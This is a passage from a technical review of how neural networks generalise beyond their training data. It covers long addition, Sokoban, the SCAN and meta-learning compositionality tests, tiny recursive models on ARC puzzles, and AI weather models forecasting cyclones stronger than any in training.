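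This design guarantees that every column gets the same treatment. Wei also trained the network directly on the correct next state of each cell, rather than on sums and their answers, which gave it the solution to the hardest part. The result shows that a network can apply a learned rule a million times without a mistake, but not that it could have found the rule from examples of addition.

Other designs with built-in states have had similar success. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), an ordinary transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got none of the 100-digit sums right, while a model with a built-in state machine learned the exact rule for carrying. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained small controllers on step-by-step records of sums with at most three digits. Several could then add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, but success depended on the training schedule,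 and more training didn't always help.

### Sokoban with more boxes

Working step by step also helps with tasks that don't involve numbers. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a marked square. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve these puzzles by generating a video of the solution. They trained the models on puzzles with up to three boxes, then tested them on 100 puzzles with four boxes and 100 with five. A solution counted only if every move was legal and every box ended on a marked square. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

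| How the model generates the video | Up to 3 boxes | 4 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 51 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight frames at a time | 75 | 23 | 10 |
| One frame at a time | 83 | 51 | 37 |
| One frame at a time, with corrective training | 91 | 74 | 54 |

A model that generates one frame at a time can base each move on the position it has just drawn and continue until the puzzle is finished. If the model instead generates all the frames together, the video has a fixed length, no longer than the longest in training, so the model cannot solve a larger puzzle that needs a longer video. The model that generated all the frames together was also much worse on familiar puzzles, so the comparison does not isolate the ability to handle more boxes.

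In the corrective training, Zhang and colleagues found where the model's own solutions had gone wrong and trained it on better moves from those points. This training also included 5,000 harder puzzles, which may account for part of the improvement.

Generating one frame at a time did worse than generating several when models trained on robot videos had to move blocks in a new arrangement. The one-frame model solved 4% of the tasks, compared with 14% for the model that generated all the frames together and 36% for the one that generated eight at a time. Working in small steps suits longer problems of the same kind, but it may not help with other changes.

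### Whether 95% can count as knowing addition

People make slips in long sums. Someone who makes one slip in every 400 columns will get only about 95% of 20-digit sums right, but we would still say that this person knows how to add. Wei argues that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned addition at all, since the rule has no exceptions, but by that standard hardly anyone knows addition.

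But the networks' errors often don't fit the pattern that slips would produce. With learned stopping and the best number of loops, Kuo and colleagues' networks averaged at least 90% on 30-digit sums. If they had only made slips at a constant rate per column, they would have averaged at least 81% on 60-digit sums and more on shorter ones. Their average from 20 to 60 digits was 45%, so something else went wrong as the sums grew. In Shintani's experiment, the tens digit tended to be too low when that column produced no carry and too high when it did, a regularity that careless slips would not normally show.

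Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured by digit or by whole answer. *NCPU* (2026) reports that networks trained to add binary numbers of three or more digits got at least 98% of the digits right for numbers of up to eight digits. At 98% accuracy per digit, about 83% of nine-digit answers would be completely correct if the errors were independent.

A high score on complete answers can also be misleading, because long carries are rare in random sums. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that uses only the five columns to the right to determine whether there is a carry will get about 1,999 out of 2,000 random 100-digit sums right, but it will fail on 9,999,999 + 1. In Wei's tests, adding two random binary numbers of a million digits each took the automaton only 22 steps, while adding 1 to a binary number made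 up of a million ones took 1,000,001.

A good test therefore includes sums chosen for their carries as well as their length. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) included such sums in its tests of small transformers trained on reversed sums of numbers up to 999. The transformers were still generally accurate when every column produced the largest possible carry, but less so with three or four numbers to add. A person who gets 95% of long sums right has a better claim to know addition than the network that looks only five columns away and gets 99.95% right, provided the person's mistakes are no more common when a carry passes through many columns.

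## Known words in new combinations: the SCAN tests and training on many small languages

A new sentence, like a long sum, combines familiar parts by familiar rules. Someone who learns the verb "skip" can understand "skip twice" without having heard the phrase. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain this kind of systematic generalisation. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate the argument by noting that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A program that builds sentences out of symbols has this property by default, because it represents both sentences with the same parts. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that learning one sentence will enable it to understand the other.

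### Turning commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test for modern networks. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with a sequence of actions that the network must produce. For example:

jump opposite left after walk around left
→ LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

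"Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. "After" means doing the second half of the command first.

Lake and Baroni tested 180 designs of recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM from the Nim experiments, and trained each design five times. In each experiment they held back a different set of commands for the test. For the "jump" experiment, the training data included "jump" by itself and all the commands with other verbs, but none of the 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump". The table gives the percentage of test commands that the networks translated correctly.

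| Commands held back | Best design for that test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Sequences of more than 22 actions | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The same network design therefore scored almost 100% on one test and almost zero on another. A network that had learned that "twice" means doing any preceding action two times would have needed only one example of "jump" to carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data.

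The random test did not require such rules. Only 102 commands contain neither "and" nor "after", and every other command uses one of those words to join two of the 102 (102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910). A network can do well by learning each of the 102 short commands and how to join them. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on 2% of the commands, every short command in the test had also occurred in training.

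The networks did better with "turn left" because they had seen its action, LTURN, in many sequences for commands such as "walk left". Even so, one typical network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". The low scores on long sequences resemble the failures on long sums, and were partly due to the networks stopping too early. When the researchers supplied the correct length, the best design's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

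### What one example of "jump" tells a learner

English speakers know that "jump" is a verb, but to the network it was an arbitrary symbol. A person told that "dax" is a verb also has information that the network lacked. "Jump" made up about a tenth of the training examples and always occurred alone, while "walk", "run" and "look" occurred in thousands of combinations. These data are consistent both with "jump" combining like the other verbs and with it never combining with anything. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to biases present in the training set.

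Lake and Baroni had considered this objection, so they added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 such commands, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. They saw this gradual improvement as further evidence that the network did not work by rules, because a learner with a rule for "twice" should need hardly any examples. But 32 commands are less than half a percent of those with "jump", so the original score of nearly zero was a poor guide to what the network could do with slightly better training data.

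Adding more verbs to the training data can also help. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) did this while keeping the single isolated example of "jump" and the original test. Standard transformers and LSTMs then generalised much better to combinations with "jump". The original data had only three other verbs that behaved like "jump". With so few, a network may be able to learn the phrases for each verb separately.

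*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, avoided the objection by testing networks on new combinations of words, such as "around" and "right", that had all occurred in many contexts in training. The networks generalised considerably more, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up confirmed that they did not learn the underlying rules.

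Other researchers changed the design of the network. A model that separated grammar from word meanings did substantially better than earlier recurrent networks. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) gave an LSTM a component for translating individual words, and most versions reached 99% on the "jump" test in at least one run. Another method, which generated extra training examples, succeeded in every run. Convolutional networks also did better on the "jump" test, but their errors were still unsystematic. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that these networks scored almost zero on longer sequences.

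A design that solves one of these tests may therefore have little general ability. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that even success on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalisation. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) measured how much the combinations in the test differed from those in training. Three network designs scored close to 100% when the difference was small, but their accuracy fell as the difference grew.

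### A new language in every exercise

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed its training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019) had already applied meta-learning to SCAN by training networks with changing word meanings.

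The transformer was small, with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 exercises, each with its own invented language of four words for colours and three "function" words that repeated or rearranged the colours around them. In each exercise, the network received 14 phrases with their translations, followed by a new phrase to translate. "Dax" might mean red in one exercise and "repeat three times" in the next, so the network had to work out the word's meaning from the examples instead of storing it in the weights.

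The table shows part of the language that Lake and Baroni reserved for the test.

| Phrase | Translation | What the phrase shows |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | A colour word |
| wif | green | A colour word |
| lug | blue | A colour word |
| dax fep | red red red | "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first |
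| dax kiki lug | blue red | "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |

To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the network must first translate "wif blicket dax" as green, red, green, and then put blue in front. Another colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN.

The network's weights did not change during the test. In the best of ten training runs, its top-ranked answer was right every time. A transformer trained only on the 14 examples got nothing right in any of ten runs. On SCAN's "jump" test, the new method reduced the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%.

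For the SCAN test, the researchers shuffled the meanings of "jump", "walk", "run", "look", "left" and "right" from one exercise to the next. The network therefore practised on combinations containing "jump", though the word's meaning kept changing, and this removed the misleading evidence that "jump" always stands alone. The result shows that a standard network can learn to use a new word from one example, but it doesn't show that the network could have done so with the original training data.

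### Mistakes that people and the network share

Lake and Baroni gave the same test language to 25 people, who could see the examples while they answered. People were right 80.7% of the time, and the network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers instead of always taking the most probable one. For translations longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

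People and the network made similar mistakes. In 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's, they translated every word as a single colour, even a function word such as "fep". In 23.3% of people's errors with "kiki" and 13.8% of the network's, they kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

However, Lake and Baroni had trained this version of the network to make such mistakes. To match people's accuracy, they gave it the correct translation in 80% of training cases and a wrong one, produced by translating word for word or misapplying a rule, in the other 20%. The similar scores and shared types of error are therefore not independent evidence that the network thinks like a person. A hand-written program with the rules built in, which made the same types of error, predicted people's answers about equally well. The network also tended to do worse on the phrases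 that people found harder, with a correlation of 0.79, but there were only ten phrases.

In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without seeing any examples. Most gave each word one colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. The network produced similar guesses after training on other participants' answers. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks with this kind of practice, like people, learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

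### Rules that the network had not practised

The method did not help with every kind of new input. The network got everything wrong on SCAN's test of longer sequences. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new exercise resembles those in training, even if its phrases are new.

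Most of the 200 small languages used to check the network during training closely resembled ones it had trained on. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of them had a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training under different names. In the three languages where the network did worst, it got 41% to 54% of the answers right, and in the worst of these it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times". But these were the three lowest scores of 200, and Woydt and colleagues appear to have tested the version trained to make human-like mistakes.

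Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained only on correct translations. They generated 100 new phrases in the reserved language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. For one type of phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the word seen only in isolation meant green, but 16% when it meant yellow. A system that applied the rule would be equally accurate with either colour.

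In training, every function word had produced between two and eight colours. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the word for "three times" to mean "once" or "nine times", the network could not learn the new meaning. Difficulty with longer outputs could explain the failure on nine repetitions, but not the failure on one. They also trained a new network without any rules that produced four colours. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised rules that produced fewer colours and rules that produced more. This is strong evidence that it had learned particular kinds of repetition rather than the general concept. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on these rules, but it would be surprising if someone who could repeat a colour three or five times had trouble with four.

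They also argue that better scores alone could not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why people's abilities always come in related groups. Lake and Baroni's results suggest that practice can produce this pattern in a network, but a network trained on different exercises can lack it.

### When words swap roles

Varied training may help by making shortcuts more difficult to learn. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, examined this with a simpler task. A network reads three symbols that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two symbols of another group, which it must complete by the same pattern. With words in place of their arbitrary symbols, two problems might be:

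cup tree cup, lamp boat → lamp
cup tree tree, lamp boat → boat

In the most biased version of the training data, half of the vocabulary occurred only in role A and the other half only in role B. If "cup" and "lamp" are always A and "tree" and "boat" are always B, the network can identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it with the first two. It can copy the fourth word if the third is an A word, and the fifth otherwise.

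For the test, Li and Webb reversed the roles in problems such as "tree cup tree, boat lamp". The right answer is "boat", but the shortcut gives "lamp". Networks trained on 100 symbols with fixed roles did almost perfectly on ordinary problems but failed on reversed ones. Networks trained on 100 symbols that could take either role passed the reversed test. Networks trained on larger vocabularies also passed it, even when every symbol had kept one role in training.

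A likely reason is that the shortcut requires the network to store which half of the vocabulary each symbol belongs to. That is easy for 100 symbols but much harder for 10,000, whereas the procedure for comparing two symbols is the same for any vocabulary size.

The transformers had the design of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They had about 86 million weights with 100 symbols and 94 million with 10,000. The extra weights are mostly entries for the larger vocabulary, so network size is unlikely to explain the difference in results. A simpler network with 17 million weights and no attention showed the same pattern, though it learned about half as fast. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data mattered more than the network's design.

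They also changed the network's internal activity at the third symbol to represent the other pattern, much as researchers had changed a disc in Othello-GPT, and counted how often the answer changed to match. When networks first reached 95% accuracy, this happened 5% of the time with 100 symbols and nearly always with 500 or more. Using ten longer patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 symbols to 95%. Longer training also raised it for small vocabularies, so a lack of variety sometimes only delayed the more general method. Other conditions seem to affect the measure too, because training without fixed roles gave 98% in the experiment on fixed roles, which apparently also used 100 symbols.

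The effect of variety also depends on the size of the network. With only 50 symbols, the figure was 96% for a transformer with half a million weights when it first became accurate, and 0% for the one with 86 million. The small network took longer to solve the task, and Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

The reversed test used only symbols and patterns from training, so it resembles the "jump" test more than the test with four repetitions. A more even mix of training rules does not always help. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained Lake and Baroni's network with all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, it barely generalised.

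## Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

Words changed meaning between Lake and Baroni's exercises, but the rules all came from one narrow family, and the network failed on rules outside it. The AI researcher François Chollet had published a harder test of this kind in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), in which each visual puzzle has its own rule.

### A new rule for every puzzle

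An ARC puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver must find the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to one or two new inputs. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. In the simple invented puzzle below, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green.

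```
Example 1            Example 2            New input
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 1 0     0 0 0      1 0 2
0 0 1  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 1 0      0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 1      0 2 0     0 2 0      3 0 0
```

The rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column and stack up. In the new grid, the blue cell drops one row and lands on the green one, and the red cell drops two rows. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 0, 1 0 0 and 3 0 2.

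Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted the test puzzles to require rules that the solver had not practised. If the test puzzles reused the training rules, a system could do well by recognising which of a few hundred known rules applied. The puzzles do share basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, which a system can learn from the training puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has 1,000 and 120. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark and its competitions, also keeps hidden puzzles for checking results.

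### Many passes through a small network

Two unusually small networks did well on ARC puzzles in 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network with 27 million weights. Its two small transformers repeatedly update an internal state, one more often than the other, which the researchers compare to slow planning and fast detailed work in the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two transformers with a single two-layer transformer and has 7 million weights.

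The Tiny Recursive Model stores its current answer and a separate set of working notes as lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times, each time using the puzzle's input, the current answer and the previous notes, and then uses the notes to update the answer. Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the network can take up to 16 steps. Each step has the depth of a 42-layer network (2 layers × 7 updates × 3 rounds), so 16 steps reach a depth of 672 layers without adding weights.

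To solve a new input grid, each network receives only that grid and a code for the puzzle, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The code has to indicate which rule to apply, because neither network receives the example pairs at that point. Lake and Baroni's transformer differed in that its input included the example phrases.

Two or three pairs are very little training data, so the developers made about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids, and shifting their contents. Every variant has its own code. At test time, the network answers every variant of the new input, software reverses the changes in its answers, and the two most common results become the two attempts.

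Wang and colleagues' network solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6% and 7.8%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists it as the winner of the 2025 first prize for papers. An ordinary transformer with the same training as Wang and colleagues' network solved 21.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0% and 4.9%, but another language model, Grok 4, did considerably better than either small network.

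The figure of 7 million weights covers the network that all the puzzles share but leaves out the codes. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, points out that with 1,000 puzzles, 1,000 variants of each, and 512 numbers per code, the codes contain about 512 million adjustable numbers.

### Training on the examples of the evaluation puzzles

The training data for both networks included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, as Wang and colleagues state in their paper. According to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's analysis of their network, the training set for ARC-AGI-1 had 960 puzzles: the 400 training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles. McGovern lists a similar mixture of 1,280 puzzles for the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-2, including the example pairs of all 120 evaluation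 puzzles.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) write in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that the codes of the evaluation puzzles do not overlap with those in training. This conflicts with the other accounts and is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the network fails completely without the right code. A code that training had never adjusted could not contain any information about its puzzle's rule.

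Training on the example pairs is fair, because every solver is supposed to learn from them and the training data did not include the correct outputs for the test inputs. But it means the networks had trained on every rule in the test, so their scores measure generalisation from a few examples of a rule to a new input for the same rule. A finished network can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. In the terms used for the other cases, this is adaptation, not zero-shot success.

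Scores on public puzzles could also be too high because the developers had adjusted their design until it worked on them. ARC Prize therefore ran Wang and colleagues' whole method, including the training, on hidden puzzles. It solved 32% of 100 hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, compared with about 41% of the public ones, and 2% of 120 hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 was at the high end of what ARC Prize would expect from differences in difficulty, but far smaller than it would expect if the method worked only on the public puzzles. So the training procedure can learn rules its developers have never seen, at least in ARC-AGI-1. The run on those 100 puzzles took more than nine hours.

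### Removing the votes, the codes and the extra steps

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested which parts of the Tiny Recursive Model affect its score. They ran a trained copy that ARC Prize published on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They counted only the network's first choice, which is one reason their scores are lower than the published 44.6%.

| Condition | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
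| 1,000 variants with voting | 40.00 |
| Original puzzle only, no voting | 29.25 |
| Voting, with a blank code for every puzzle | 0 |
| Voting, with a random wrong code for each puzzle | 0 |
| Voting, after the first recursion step | 38.25 |
| Voting, after the fourth recursion step | 40.50 |

Voting added 10.75 percentage points, more than a quarter of the full score. It works because rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours usually leaves the rule unchanged. The developers supplied this knowledge, so the network did not have to discover it.

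A person would also score zero under the same conditions, because without the examples nobody could tell whether the coloured cells in a grid should fall, change colour or form a mirror image. The network never sees the examples at test time, so the code is its only source of information about the rule, and a wrong code probably makes it apply the rule of another puzzle. The result confirms that the network can't infer a rule from the input grid alone, but it doesn't show whether the code gives access to a general rule or to something narrower.

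The recursion results are more surprising, since the design is supposed to improve an answer gradually. The network reached nearly all of its final score after the first step, and running it for longer than in training changed nothing. ARC Prize found something similar in Wang and colleagues' network. Allowing eight improvement steps during training instead of one doubled its score, but most of the benefit remained when the trained network could take only one step at test time. Training the network to correct its own answers seems to improve its first answer. ARC Prize also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of its score when it used the same repeated improvement, so the division into slow and fast parts mattered little.

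The extra steps help more in Sudoku, where the rules stay the same but one wrong digit can affect the whole grid. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) report that their version of the network solved 85.1% of very hard Sudokus with 8 improvement steps, 91.2% with the 16 used in training and 96.7% with 64. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), networks that reuse their layers steadily reduced the number of wrong cells over 16 steps, while networks that do not reuse them did not improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra steps help little on ARC because its solutions usually need only a few transformations.

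### A stored program or a newly learned rule

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the network may work like a "neural hash map", a table in which each code retrieves a program for one puzzle, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal activity. ARC Prize describes such systems as training a network's weights directly to represent a program that solves the task. On this view, the system works out a new rule by training on the example pairs.

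The two descriptions are compatible, because the network learned its programs during training and the finished network could work by looking them up. It can't be retrieving stored answers, because the answers to the test inputs were never in its training data. For each puzzle it solved, it must have used two or three examples to learn something that also worked on a new input.

It is less clear how much training on one puzzle helps the network solve others. When ARC Prize trained Wang and colleagues' network on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560, its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concludes that learning from other puzzles has limited benefits and that most of the performance comes from training on the puzzles in the test.

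However, training on some of the 400 evaluation puzzles could still help the network solve others. Training a separate network on each puzzle would be a better comparison, but ARC Prize did not have time to do this. It expected the result to be close to the 21% scored by CompressARC, Liao and Gu's system, which trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time. If that guess is right, about half of the 41% comes from learning shared between puzzles, and ARC Prize's summary understates the importance of this shared learning. ARC Prize later reported CompressARC's score as about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, so a system can solve a substantial share of the puzzles with no knowledge from other puzzles except what its designers build in.

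McGovern tested whether earlier puzzles help with new ones. He trained a Tiny Recursive Model on public puzzles for more than 700,000 steps, after which it scored 10% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. He then entered it in the 2025 competition, where it trained for 12,500 more steps on the examples from the hidden puzzles and solved 6.67% of those puzzles. A network that started with random weights still scored near zero after 12,500 steps. But that network was learning all 1,280 public puzzles, not just the new ones, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of earlier training. McGovern also notes that much of what carried over may concern grid sizes and colours instead of the transformations.

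Another of McGovern's experiments bears on whether the shared network works like a lookup table. If it were a general interpreter that could carry out any rule named by a code, it should be able to solve a new puzzle after learning only a new code. He took a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and adapted it to the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The score stayed close to zero when training could change only the codes, but rose much further when training could change all the weights.

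This is evidence that the network stores part of each new rule in the shared weights and has no general set of operations it can combine as needed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new puzzles were considerably harder than the old ones, and the training procedure may have missed codes that would have worked.

McGovern also found that the codes for variants of the same puzzle were hardly more similar than the codes for unrelated puzzles. The codes alone therefore give little evidence that the network treats a puzzle and its mirror image as one rule, though the shared weights might still represent the connection. When he redesigned the codes so that all variants shared one puzzle code and had a separate label for the rotation or colour swap, the results got worse.

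Overall, the evidence suggests that these systems learn new rules by training on them. They need very few examples, but they learn slowly. Jolicoeur-Martineau's training for ARC took about three days on four powerful processors, although the puzzles are meant to be easy for people. The rules the systems learn are also unreliable. McGovern's network got nearly all of its training examples right but failed about 90% of the public test puzzles, so a rule that fit the examples was usually not the right one.

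### Newer recursive networks and broadly trained models

Researchers have since modified the design in many ways. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added learned random variation to the internal state, so the network can follow several lines of calculation for the same puzzle. Glass and colleagues merged the answer and the notes into a single state, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. Their network reads its answer only from the slow parts. Their training puzzles and variants were the same as Jolicoeur-Martineau's. They also cite the Universal Reasoning Model, which has twice as many layers as their network and was trained for twice as many passes through the data.

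| Network | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 2025 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Glass and colleagues, 2026 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Baek and colleagues, 2026 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| Universal Reasoning Model, one attempt per puzzle | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The improvement on ARC-AGI-1 is fairly consistent, but most of the differences on ARC-AGI-2 mean little. With 120 puzzles, the gap between 7.8% and 8.3% is less than one puzzle, and McGovern's replication of the original Tiny Recursive Model reached 10% without any changes meant to improve it. Only the Universal Reasoning Model clearly stands out, and its extra size and training may explain why.

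Models with much broader training now do far better. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A newer version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid pairs with interactive environments in which the player has to discover what to do. In September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

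Language models like these read a puzzle's examples from their input and can attempt the puzzle without a code for it or any training on it, so they are closer to the kind of solver Chollet had in mind than the small recursive networks. Their success doesn't show which part of their training made the difference, because they also have far more weights and can use much more computation per puzzle. Outsiders also don't know how many similar puzzles were in the training data, although the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the test puzzles were hidden.

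### Right answers from an unintended rule

A solver can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In the invented puzzle, a program that reads the colours as numbers could sort each column from smallest to largest. Sorting turns the first column of the new input, 1, 0, 3, into 0, 1, 3, and the last, 2, 0, 0, into 0, 0, 2. The answer is correct, and sorting also fits both examples. But if a red cell started above a blue one, sorting would swap them and falling would not. Most ARC puzzles have only one or two test inputs, so a shortcut like this can easily go unnoticed.

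In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues published ConceptARC, a collection with several puzzles for each basic concept, such as inside and outside, to check whether a solver handles the concept consistently. Both small recursive networks were trained on ConceptARC, so it can't serve as an independent test of them.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked language models and people to give the answer and state the rule they had used. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them gave about as many correct answers as people did. But their stated rules often relied on superficial features of the grids and matched the intended concept much less often than people's rules did. When the models received the grids as images, they gave far fewer correct answers, yet they often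 stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

These results come from 2025 models, and models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 may rely less on such shortcuts. A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence, because it may differ from the rule that produced the answer. The small recursive networks cannot state a rule, so researchers would have to test them on additional inputs for the same puzzle, chosen so that the likely shortcuts and the intended rule give different answers.

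## Weather models and storms stronger than any in training

The physical laws behind the weather, unlike the rules of an ARC puzzle, are largely known, and forecasters have used them in computer models for decades. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. A learned model has no such equations, and its network instead takes the state of the atmosphere as input, such as the wind, temperature and pressure at each grid point, and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input until the forecast is complete.

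Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that these models therefore still depend on physical modelling for their data and starting conditions. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than physical models, and the best forecast ordinary weather more accurately.

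The laws of motion are the same for storms of any strength, so a storm stronger than any in training is an input shift. A physical model applies its usual equations to it, but a learned model can forecast it only if what it learned from weaker storms, or from other weather, still holds.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing strong storms from the training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from category 1 to category 5. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.

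The researchers used FourCastNet, a transformer that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One training set left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. A control set left out the same amount of other weather but kept the strong cyclones. Another set left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks with different random starting weights on each of these sets and on the full data.

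Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, their criterion for category 5. According to the study's supporting information, one of these storms never happened and was produced by mistake by the physical model behind ERA5. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

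| Training data | Forecast pressure for storms that fell below 970 hPa |
|---|---|
| Everything | Follows the fall fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| Control set, with all strong cyclones | About the same |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Barely below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| None in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

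Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data or the control set predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong cyclones in training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a category 3 storm and seen no sign of a problem in them.

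The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would strengthen for about a day, then much more slowly near that pressure. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. None of their forecasts reached the true minimum pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

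### From one ocean to another

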